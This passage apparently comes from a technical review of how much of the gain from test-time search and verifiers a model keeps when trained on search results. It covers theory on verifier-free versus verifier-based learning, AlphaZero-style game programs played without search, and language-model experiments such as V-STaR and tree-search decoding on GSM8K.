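| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic questions) | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
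| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |

These figures are probably optimistic, because Huang and colleagues trained only on pairings where best-of-N had looked especially promising. They also tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint from each run. Even so, the tuned Phi3.5-Mini didn't fully match the accuracy of best-of-50 search.

A bigger problem is that the model may have been tested on the same prompts it was trained on. Huang and colleagues describe sampling answers for "each prompt in the dataset" and report the lift "on the dataset", without mentioning separate training and test prompts for this experiment. If the prompts were the same, some or all of the lift could come from memorization.

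The theory does cover new prompts from the same source. A high retained share can't show where the generator's knowledge came from, because it occurs both in the game with fixed flips, where knowledge moved from the checker to the generator, and in sharpening, where the generator had the knowledge from the start. A better test is to repeat the training with the model's own scores in place of the verifier. If the gain is about the same, the verifier's outside information wasn't necessary. Experiments that reward answers at random extend this idea.

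### Learning from correct answers or from scores

A gain can also shrink because of what the developer leaves out of the training data. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from correct answers with learning from scores. In the paper, a "verifier-free" method gives the learner correct answers but no scores, while a "verifier-based" method uses scores in training, at test time, or both. Fine-tuning on answers that passed a checker therefore counts as verifier-free, and training a model by reinforcement learning and then running it alone counts as verifier-based. This means the paper's theorem does not compare using a verifier at test time with doing without one.

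The model has a budget of H tokens, and its reward depends on both correctness and speed. The reward is zero for each token until the model reaches the correct solution, and one for each token after that. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution at token 300 gets a total reward of about 700.

The theorem requires two conditions on the base model. One is heterogeneity, which is high when different ways of answering the same problem earn very different rewards, for example because some correct solutions are short and others are long. The other is anti-concentration, which means the model must have at least a fixed chance, c, of writing an answer that scores well above the model's average on that problem.

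Under these conditions, Setlur and colleagues compare both kinds of method with the best expert that stays within a fixed statistical distance of the base model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the results for n training examples are:

- Any verifier-free method can fall short of the expert by H/√n.
- Their verifier-based method falls short by at most H/(cn).

If n and H are both 10,000, the first figure is 100 and the second is 1/c. When the data grows in proportion to the token budget, the gap grows as √H.

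The learner that copies correct answers does worse because its training data doesn't show which ones are efficient. It is trained to reproduce a mixture of short and long solutions, all presented as equally good, from too few examples. The learner with scores can favor the highest-scoring answers. After training, both can run without a verifier. The method in the theorem trains a verifier and uses it to train a generator, and the theorem evaluates the generator's performance.

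The maximum reward grows faster than the gap, so a gap of √H is 1% of the maximum when H is 10,000 and 0.1% when H is a million. Setlur and colleagues argue that at large budgets their method must also be solving more problems, not just solving the same ones faster, but the theorem is about reward, not accuracy. It is also a worst-case result, so a verifier-free method may do much better with a particular expert.

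Setlur and colleagues tested the comparison in a toy experiment. Each prompt has five symbols, and a hidden rule, the same for all prompts, translates each symbol into another. An answer is correct if it contains the five translated symbols in a row. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT2-xl, an older language model, on correct answers found by repeated sampling, and trained another by reinforcement learning against a learned verifier. The second copy nearly matched the expert until the token budget became large, while the first fell further behind as the budget grew. But when the base model's answers varied little, the fine-tuned copy did better.

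The experiment on competition mathematics compared two systems. One was a model fine-tuned to write several wrong solutions followed by a correct one, with no verifier at test time. The other was best-of-N with a learned verifier at test time. Best-of-N was about eight times as efficient with test-time tokens and about six times as efficient with training data. These figures can't be converted into a retained share, because the fine-tuning taught the model to make repeated attempts instead of training it only on the verifier's picks. The result again depended on how varied the answers were. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, fine-tuning was 2.1 points more accurate on the problems with the least variation, and best-of-N was 4.7 points more accurate on those with the most.

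Setlur and colleagues also checked anti-concentration on these problems. About a quarter of the base model's correct answers scored far enough above average, so they estimate c as roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. That makes c about 5% for a problem the model solves 20% of the time, and about 0.25% for one it solves 1% of the time, where 1/c is 400. The theorem uses the smallest c across all problems, so the guarantee is weak if the base model rarely solves some of them. The theory of sharpening has a similar weakness, since a few hard prompts can make C very large.

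### When fine-tuning needs less data than best-of-N

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares fine-tuning on n good answers with best-of-N using a verifier trained on n of the base model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The good answers come from an ideal source rather than the base model, so fine-tuning has access to outside knowledge. The comparison is still useful here because it shows how much a model can learn from each kind of training example.

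In the simplest case, every prompt has one correct response of T tokens, and some model in the class can produce all of these responses. If the marks depend only on the final token, as they do when a grader looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem, the error rates are at most about:

- Fine-tuning: d log T / n
- Best-of-N: d T log n / (−log(1 − α) n)

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the class of models is, and α is the base model's lowest chance of being right on any prompt. For responses of T = 1,000 tokens, log T is about 7. Fine-tuning has the advantage because each example contains every token of a correct response, while the verifier gets only one mark per response and has to learn a more complicated rule. Somerstep and colleagues prove that drawing more candidates at test time can't remove the dependence on T in general. If the marks depend on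 the whole response, however, the dependence falls to log T for best-of-N as well.

Low coverage also increases the bound for best-of-N and the number of candidates that the theory recommends. Reducing α from 50% to 1% multiplies the bound by about 69. With 10,000 training examples, the recommended number of candidates is about 41 when α is 20% and about 920 when α is 1%.

The result can reverse when no model in the class can reproduce the training responses exactly. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case with two models, one of which would always get the final token right. Fine-tuning chooses the other, which always gets it wrong, because fine-tuning measures how well a model predicts each token when all the earlier tokens are correct. At test time the model continues from its own tokens, so one early mistake can ruin the rest of the response. In this setting, the accuracy of best-of-N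 approaches a level that depends on how well the best available verifier can recognize correct answers.

Fine-tuning can also lose its advantage when the training responses vary. If the class of models is finite and only the final token matters, fine-tuning can need a number of examples proportional to T, while the bound for best-of-N no longer depends on T.

This removes most of the apparent conflict with Setlur and colleagues. Fine-tuning does well when each problem has one consistent solution that the model can produce, and worse when the solutions vary widely. The answers a verifier accepts from a language model will often vary widely. If a developer fine-tunes on a mixture of short and long passing answers and loses much of the search gain, the generator may still be able to learn to solve the problems alone. Training it on the verifier's scores, or on only the most efficient passing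 answers, might keep more of the gain.

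## Board games played with search switched off

In games like chess and Go, a program can apply the rules exactly, and researchers can count how many positions it examines before each move. This makes games good for comparing a network that plays with search and the same network playing alone. As in Countdown, missing information can't explain why a network plays worse without search, because the rules and the current position determine which moves are best. The main complication is that most of these networks learned from search during training, so turning search off at test time doesn't remove everything it contributed.

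### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

The best-known examples of expert iteration are AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, and AlphaZero, its successor for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method. A neural network reads a position and produces a policy, or generator, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates who will win.

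Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of:

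Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability under the policy, N is the number of simulations that have taken it, and c is a constant. The total is the sum of N over all moves from that position.

Suppose c is 1.5, results run from −1 to 1, and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a policy probability of 60%, 80 visits and an average result of 0.1. Move B has a probability of 10%, 4 visits and an average result of 0.5. The formula scores A at 0.21 and B at 0.80, so the next simulation tries B. If B's results stay good, it will eventually get most of the visits.

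Each move's share of the visits becomes its probability under the search. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π is the search's probability for each move, and p is the network's. The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights. In the example, training would raise the network's probability for B above 10%. The next games use the updated network, so the search starts from better move probabilities and evaluations.

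The rules and the value network together act as the verifier. The rules are exact, but they only determine which moves are legal and who has won a finished game. The value network, which is learned, evaluates unfinished positions. The training signal contains more information than in ordinary verifier-selected fine-tuning, because the network learns from the search's probabilities for all the moves instead of from a single selected move.

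### The network on its own

Researchers usually measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win, so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. Ratings from different games or different groups of opponents aren't comparable.

In one tournament, Silver and colleagues entered both the full AlphaGo Zero system, with five seconds per move, and its network alone, which always played its most probable move. The full system reached an Elo rating of 5,185 and the network alone reached 3,055. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. That figure is an extrapolation, but AlphaGo Zero was clearly far weaker without search.

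AlphaGo Zero's network was a strong player even without search, though search made it much stronger. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament using search on 176 graphics processors. The ratings imply that AlphaGo Zero's network alone, which had started training from random play, would score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan.

The 2,130 points are the residual gain, D − C. Calculating the retained share would require ratings for the untrained network with and without search, and the result would be of little use for judging this kind of training. An untrained network's evaluations are random, so a search that relies on them is probably weak, and the finished network alone would far outperform it. Over repeated rounds, the network surpasses the level of the early searches, while the search improves along with it.

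For *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style chess network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. He rated it at several search budgets in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
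| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches add half of the total gain. Later searches each add less, perhaps partly because at the two largest budgets the program followed several lines at once and had to choose each line before it had the results of the others.

The AlphaGo Zero comparison is hard to interpret because a network trained on short searches can't be expected to match a much longer search at test time. Braun's figures help here. The training games used 300 searches per move at first and 800 by the end, so the row for 1,000 searches is close to what the network was trained to imitate. The network alone is still 1,267 points weaker, so the gap isn't just a result of searching longer at test time than in training. The figures don't show whether a larger network or longer training would close the gap.

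In Hex, the gap between play with and without search narrowed as training went on. The two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) saved networks from three stages of one training run on a 9×9 board and tested each with and without an 800-simulation tree search.

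| Stage of training | Lead of tree search over the network alone | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 of 450 | 481 | 94% |
| Epoch 230 | 244 | 80% |
| Epoch 450 | 171 | 73% |

Each pair of players met once with each color for every legal first move, and many first moves give one side a large advantage. Two perfect players would therefore split the games evenly, and the lead has to shrink as both approach perfect play, so a small lead doesn't show that the network had absorbed most of what search could add. On the larger 13×13 board, an AlphaZero-style network that had finished training was still 269 points weaker without tree search than with it, compared with 123 points for a similar network on the 9×9 board.

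The same paper shows that better search during training produces a better network. Anthony and colleagues trained networks with three kinds of search, then compared how well they played without any. The networks trained with tree search were the strongest, and the weakest were those trained with a simple search that doesn't adapt its simulations to earlier results.

The third method, policy gradient search, ranked between the other two. Instead of building a tree, it fine-tunes a copy of part of the network on simulations from the current game, and resets the copy when a new game starts. With the same network, it was about 65 points stronger than the simple search. After each method had trained its own network, the gap was 335 points, judging by the two agents' matches against MoHex 2.0, a strong Hex program. Most of that difference probably came from training, where each round built on the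 last.

Policy gradient search is also hard to separate from training, because it stores what it learns about a game in the network's weights and discards it when the game ends. If a gain disappears when this search is off, the weights may have been able to store it for a single game, but either nobody tried to keep it or it would not have carried over to other games.

### Search added only at test time

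A network can benefit from search even if it was trained without search. In *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning*, Scheiermann and Konen (2022) trained agents by self-play without any tree search. Each agent learned a value function and chose the move leading to the position with the highest estimated value. Training each Othello agent took under two hours on an ordinary processor. They added tree search only for the test games.

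The main opponent was Edax, a strong Othello program with adjustable levels. The trained agents alone lost most of their games from level 2 upwards, as did a tree search of 10,000 simulations with no trained value function. Combining the two made it possible to beat Edax at level 7. The gain required both parts, since the search relied on good evaluations and corrected their mistakes.

In Connect Four, a plain tree search that moved first won 97 of 100 games against the trained agent playing without search. When Scheiermann and Konen gave the agent 1,000 simulations per move, the plain search won only one. They attribute the agent's earlier losses to training against its own near-perfect play, which left it responding badly to a weaker opponent's unusual moves. Unlike held-out puzzles, the new positions a self-play agent faces in testing depend partly on its opponent's style.

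They also tested whether using search in training was worth the extra computation. All the agents used 10,000 simulations per move at test time. In two hours of training, an agent that used 100 simulations per move could play only 12,000 games, compared with 250,000 for an agent trained without search, and it ended up weaker. When both agents trained on 250,000 games, search in training raised the win rate against Edax level 8 from 34% to 66%, but it took 30 times as much computation.

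For a developer with one ordinary computer, adding search after training clearly took less computing time than training with it. However, each move in Othello then took an average of 1.3 seconds instead of 0.4 milliseconds. Every agent in the comparison searched at test time, so the experiment measures how much search in training helps a player that also searches during play. It doesn't measure how much of that gain the network would keep when playing without search.

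### Chess without search

The largest test of chess without search is by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games between human players from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. This gave them 15.3 billion labeled moves from about 530 million positions. Stockfish ran for 50 milliseconds on each move, or about 8,864 days in total on one processor.

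Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The network reads a position and one legal move and predicts which of 128 equal ranges the winning chance falls into. To choose a move, the program scores every legal move without looking at the opponent's replies and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning.

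The network in this experiment learns from Stockfish rather than from its own search, so the training is a form of distillation. The experiment can still show how much of a search's output a network can reproduce with a fixed amount of computation. The table compares the largest transformer, which has 270 million parameters, with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. All ratings come from one tournament with 400 games per pair.

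| Player | Search at test | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
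| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The transformer is rated 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that labeled its data, which implies an expected score of about 9% against it. Larger models and more data both helped, but Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would close the gap.

The transformer solves 95.4% of the puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%), but it is 171 Elo points behind in the tournament. A puzzle needs only a short sequence of correct moves, while a full game gives a player dozens of chances to make a serious mistake. A developer who looked only at the puzzle scores would wrongly conclude that the network had made search unnecessary.

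Memorization can't explain much of this performance, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. Performance also depended on the network's depth. Among smaller models with the same total number of parameters, those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved around 80%. This is consistent with the network needing several steps of internal computation to judge a position, although going from 16 layers to 32 gave no further improvement.

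The table also shows that "without search" can mean different things. A program can play from a value network by scoring the position after each legal move, which is already a one-move search with a learned verifier. The transformer works in a similar way, with the network scoring each legal move. Only the policy-only rows use no verifier. AlphaZero's value network alone is 215 points stronger than its policy alone, and for Leela the difference is 126 points. Compared with policy alone, search adds 693 points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela.

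Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that names a move directly, as a generator would. At 9 million parameters, it solved 66% of the puzzles, compared with 83% for the version that scores moves. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, because each position gives the scoring version a label for every legal move but gives the other version only the best move. The difference largely disappeared when they trained both versions on the same number of examples.

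The paper's best-known figure is the model's rating of 2,895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on Lichess, the same model was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap arises because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish the model's occasional tactical errors more severely.

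The system also used a little search in completely winning positions, where the model gives many moves the same near-certain chance of winning and can switch between plans without finishing the game. When the model's top five moves all scored above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if its evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's choice. This probably had a small effect on the ratings, but it shows that a network playing without search can correctly evaluate a position as won and still fail to win the game.

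Ruoss and colleagues stress that the comparisons between programs are rough. For instance, AlphaZero and Leela take the whole history of the game as input, while the transformer gets little more than the current position. They also mention newer Leela transformers of similar size that play better than theirs with less computation, so a rating of 2,299 isn't the limit for a network of this kind.

### Mistakes that search hides

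Good results with search can hide errors in the network. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where they could compare the network's evaluation of every legal position with the true result. With search, the program quickly learned to play perfectly. Yet its value network was confidently wrong about some positions, predicting a loss where the player to move could force a win. The errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never come up in training.

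In some of these positions, the policy chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment. AlphaZero's training formula doesn't prevent this, because it has a separate term for each output and no term for agreement between them.

They measured the misalignment by turning the value network into a second policy, which gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value of the resulting position. The misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the program's usual move probabilities and those of the second policy. They then changed the training so that the program sometimes chose moves with the second policy, and added mirrored, rotated or color-swapped copies of positions where the value network was inconsistent.

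For two larger games, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, the researchers made AlphaZero play its least likely moves and collected positions that it judged badly. On these positions, the new method reduced misalignment from 1.41 to 0.33 in tic-tac-toe and from 0.98 to 0.43 in Connect Four. The value network's average squared error, which can be at most 4, fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four.

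Even a perfect network can have a misalignment above zero. Suppose one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose. With exact values of 1 and −1, the second policy gives the winning move a probability of only 48%. A policy that always plays the winning move is fully consistent with those values, but its measured misalignment is 0.73. Training could therefore lower the misalignment just by making the usual policy less decisive. The reduction in value error is better evidence of improvement, because that error is measured against the true results.

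Grupen and colleagues' results show that a program can play perfectly with search while its network is badly wrong about positions that search leads it to avoid, so accuracy with search is a poor guide to what a network has learned. They measured prediction errors rather than how well the network plays without search, so their results don't show that the new method produces a stronger player when search is off.

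### Boards the network didn't train on

Search has trouble correcting a network's errors when they affect the search itself. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) study a game on a 7×7 board where one square is blocked and players try to get four in a row. The first player can always win, wherever the blocked square is. They trained an AlphaZero agent for two weeks with the center square blocked, and tested it as first player against Minimax, a program that looks two moves ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula.

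With the center blocked, the agent won all 100 games even without search. With the block moved one step diagonally, it lost all 100, both without search and with 100 or 1,000 simulations per move. The rules were the same and the first player could still win, so the agent had learned to play one starting position perfectly without learning to handle a blocked square in general.

The scores make the result look more certain than it is. The agent without search always plays its most probable move, and Minimax also chooses by a fixed calculation, so those 100 games may be close to repeats of a single game. The paper also reports that a tree search with no trained network, using 10,000 simulations per move, won exactly 51 of 100 games against Minimax on both layouts. Identical scores are unlikely for a method that plays out games at random, so they may come from one set of games. If the score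 is roughly right, the search using only the rules handled the new layout better than the search guided by a trained network. A likely reason is that the trained agent's simulations usually stopped before the end of the game and relied on a value network that misjudged the new layout.

A wider test showed a larger benefit from search. Tan and Motani played ten games for each of the 49 possible positions of the blocked square and varied the number of layouts used in training. The table shows how often the agent won as first player against Minimax.

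| Layouts in training | 100 simulations per move | 1,000 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Ten times as much search raised the win rate of the agent trained on one layout from 28% to 74%, so in most layouts search made up for much of what the network hadn't learned. Training on two more layouts helped even more, raising the win rate to 90% with 100 simulations per move, which took about 6 seconds. The agent trained on one layout needed about 55 seconds per move to win 74% of its games.

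## Language models on problems with checkable answers

In board games, the rules are available in training and in play. Mathematics problems usually have an exact checker only in training, when developers can compare solutions with an answer key. A new problem has no key, so a system that chooses among its own answers at test time needs a learned verifier. Programming tasks fall in between, because many come with unit tests. In most of the experiments below, an exact checker therefore selects the training data and a less reliable verifier selects the answers at test time, so training can give the generator information that the test-time verifier lacks.

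### Training a generator and a verifier over several rounds

STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions and discards the rest. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the incorrect solutions and trains a verifier on both kinds. The experiments used LLaMA 2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. In each of three rounds, the current generator writes 16 solutions to every training problem, and these are checked against an answer key or a set of tests. The correct ones are added to the human-written solutions in the generator's training data, and all of them are added to the verifier's. The next generator is trained from the pretrained model on the generator's enlarged data.

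The verifier learns from pairs of solutions. In one problem, Andy walks 50 meters to school, comes home and then walks to the market, for a total of 140 meters, and the question is how far the market is from his house. A correct solution subtracts the 100 meters to school and back and gets 40, while an incorrect one subtracts only 50 and gets 90. A method called direct preference optimization takes a copy V of the fine-tuned model G and adjusts it to reduce:

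−log σ(β log [V(y⁺)/G(y⁺)] − β log [V(y⁻)/G(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the correct solution, y⁻ is the incorrect one, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely V stays to G. The formula rewards V for making correct solutions more probable relative to incorrect ones. At test time, the verifier's score for a solution is the probability V assigns to it.

Hosseini and colleagues also give a formula for best-of-k accuracy that avoids drawing k samples again and again. It takes N solutions to a problem, sorts them by verifier score and numbers them from zero:

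best-of-k = Σ αᵢ × C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and αᵢ is 1 if solution i is correct and 0 otherwise. Solution i is chosen only when the other k − 1 solutions in the draw all rank below it. In the paper's example, the correct solutions rank 1st, 3rd, 4th, 6th and 8th out of ten, so best-of-4 accuracy is 143/210, or 68%. A single random pick from the ten is right 50% of the time, and an exact checker choosing among four would be right 98% of the time.

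After three rounds, the generator paired with a verifier that chose among 64 solutions beat the generator alone by at least 6 points on mathematics and 4 points on code. The pair also beat the original fine-tuned generator with a verifier by similar margins, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the generator because the verifiers differ too. A one-round baseline is fairer. In that baseline, the original generator writes all 48 solutions per problem at once, and these solutions are used to train both a new generator and a verifier. The verifier in the comparison system learns from the same kind of data.

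The three-round system also beat the one-round baseline with the same number of solutions, so solutions from later generators were more useful than extra solutions from the first one. On MBPP, newer verifiers improved the combined system more than newer generators did. Much of the benefit of repeating the rounds therefore came from the improved verifier, and a developer who ran the generator alone would lose that part.

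Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to choose training data on MBPP. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and kept up to eight correct ones with the highest verifier scores. After three rounds, the generator scored 46.3% alone and 53.2% with best-of-64, so search still added 6.9 points. Choosing training data with the verifier brought no substantial improvement over the simpler method without this selection.

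### Search for answering and search for training

The full set of GSM8K figures that Xiang and colleagues reprint comes from *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Feng, Wan and colleagues treat each sentence of a solution as a move. The generator, a fine-tuned LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters, proposes up to six next sentences, and a value model estimates whether each partial solution will end in the right answer. The value model starts from the same pretrained model as the generator and is trained on the generator's graded attempts at the training problems.

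How much search helped depended heavily on the value model. The table compares three ways of judging partial solutions, using the same generator and the same simple search, which expands the most promising branches.

| Judge of partial solutions | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (generator alone) | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA 2, prompted to judge | 37.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted to judge | 45.8% | 21.0% |
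| Trained value model | 52.5% | 64.8% |

On the Game of 24, the search gain ranges from −3.5 to 52.1 points. The prompted LLaMA 2 and the trained value model are the same size, so the difference between them comes from the value model's training on marked attempts.

Feng and colleagues then tested search as a source of training data. They ran an AlphaZero-style search on the GSM8K training problems, kept the solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned the generator on them along with the original data. Tested without search, the new generator scored 47.9%. Fine-tuning on verifier-selected solutions produced without tree search reached 47.0% with 50 samples per problem and 47.5% with 100. With about 1,300 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these differences are no real evidence that tree search produced better training data.

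The paper also reports the same test on a dialogue task, scored by reward instead of accuracy. Search raised the original generator's reward from 0.39 to 2.22. After one round of fine-tuning, the generator scored 1.87 without search, keeping 81% of the gain from search. A generator trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 2.53 without search, and its gain was 117% of the gain from search. PPO made many updates while the search-based method made only one, so part of the difference may come from the amount of training.

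### How a search gain can be mismeasured

The AlphaZero-style search scored 51.9% on GSM8K, but it generated 561 tokens per problem, compared with 98 for the generator alone. Feng and colleagues therefore compared it with independent sampling of complete solutions, using a similar budget of about 500 tokens per problem. A majority vote over these solutions scored 46.8%. Weighting the votes by a learned verifier's scores raised this to 52.3%, so the tree structure did not measurably improve accuracy on this task.

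Tree search did help on the Game of 24, where the best version scored 71.3% with 670 tokens per puzzle, compared with 50.6% for weighted voting with 684. Feng and colleagues didn't fine-tune a generator on search results for this game, so their figures don't show how much of this larger gain a trained model could keep without search.

Even when the methods use equal compute, the comparison can mislead if their prompts differ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, tested language models on planning for disaster response. To write a plan, the model chooses from 26 software tools and specifies which outputs feed into which later steps. A plan counts as correct only if it matches an expert's plan exactly. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 183 tasks, with 32 plans per task and almost the same number of tokens for each method. The final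 choice is the most common plan among the candidates.

| Method | Tasks with a correct candidate | Tasks with a correct final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 139 | 121 |
| Tree search | 153 | 131 |
| Independent sampling with the tree search's prompt | 154 | 129 |

The tree search found correct plans for 14 more tasks than independent sampling, but the gain seems to come from its prompt. In this implementation, no request depended on earlier plans, so the tree search was independent sampling with a different prompt. When the independent sampler used that prompt too, the difference disappeared. Another method, which did build on earlier attempts, was not significantly better than independent sampling on GPT-4o-mini and found fewer correct plans on Qwen3.5-9B.

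Selection failures can make the gain from search look smaller than it could be. In each of the 11 sets of candidates that Chen and colleagues examined, voting missed an available correct plan on 18 to 34 tasks. They checked 60 of these failures, and in 57 the winning plan had a real mistake, such as the wrong tool or input, so the strict matching rule explains few of them. A verifier that they gave access to the tools' specifications corrected 90 of the voting errors but overturned 175 correct choices.

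These failures have a large effect on the retained share. In one run, a single attempt from Qwen3.5-9B solved 107 tasks, voting over 34 attempts solved 129, and the 34 attempts included a correct plan for 159. The search gain is therefore 22 tasks with voting and 52 with perfect selection. If fine-tuning raised the single-attempt score to 120 tasks, the retained share would be 59% of the gain from voting but 25% of the gain from perfect selection.

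### Search on a generator that has stopped improving

Xiang and colleagues ask whether search only compensates for an undertrained generator, and the evidence they cite is mixed. If that were all search did, the gain from it should disappear once further training stops improving the generator.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems until its accuracy stopped rising. They then tested search with the trained model on two groups of about 150 problems each. The original model had solved none of the "hardest" problems in 32 attempts, and had solved each of the "hard" problems in fewer than 20% of attempts. They removed test problems that closely resembled any training problem.

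The search in this experiment runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the verifier reads a solution, accepts or rejects it, and writes feedback, and the generator revises the solution if it was rejected. With feedback from an untrained verifier, the method soon stops improving because the verifier accepts many plausible but wrong solutions.

To train a better verifier, Wu and Raghunathan used the fact that mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution for comparison. They gave one copy of the model the reference solution and trained a second copy, which couldn't see the solution, to produce the same feedback. They also rewarded the second copy for accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. The verifier doesn't need reference solutions at test time, but it learned partly from them in training.

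Search still helped the generator that had stopped improving. Averaged over the two groups of problems, it solved 23.7% at the first attempt and 30.4% after 20 rounds, apparently with the model checking its own work. The trained verifier gave larger gains than the model's own checking. These results are evidence against the idea that search helped only because the generator had too little training, at least for this kind of training.

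Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator further inside the cycle. It received feedback, revised its solution, and earned a reward if the final answer matched the key. Its first attempts, made without any verifier at test time, improved too, from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. The same number of extra steps of ordinary reinforcement learning brought no improvement.

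The generator had therefore stopped improving under one training method before reaching the limit of what it could do alone. A likely reason is that ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when every attempt at a problem fails. Feedback can turn some of those failures into successes that the generator can learn from.

The table shows how the result depended on the help the generator received during this further training. The scores are averages over the two groups.

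| Help during further training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Feedback from the model itself | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| First half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Feedback from the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% |

First-attempt accuracy rose by 7.5 points with the trained verifier and by 6.1 points with the model's own feedback, which involved no reference solutions. The model still received outside information because the answer key determined the reward, but most of the improvement didn't require a better judge or a written solution. The trained verifier's lead was larger after 20 rounds, at 3.9 points.

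Wu and Raghunathan also measured how much written feedback adds to a simple verdict. They replaced the verifier's verdicts with exact ones and compared different kinds of comment on the hard problems. An untrained model's comments raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over a standard message that the solution appeared incorrect, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points. A best-of-N system with an exact checker does not use written feedback.

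The generator also had to learn to use feedback. Revising a solution worked no better than drawing new ones and letting the verifier choose until after the further training, when revising worked better. So a small gain from search can mean that the generator can't yet use the verifier's feedback, even if that feedback is good.

### Learning to judge and learning to solve

Training a model to judge solutions can also change how well it solves problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems. The other also wrote solutions, but they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether a given solution was right. The training examples for judging were half right and half wrong solutions, so the model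 couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

The table shows the models' average accuracy in solving problems from six test sets, with the average length of their answers.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) |
| 3 billion | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) |
| 7 billion | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) |

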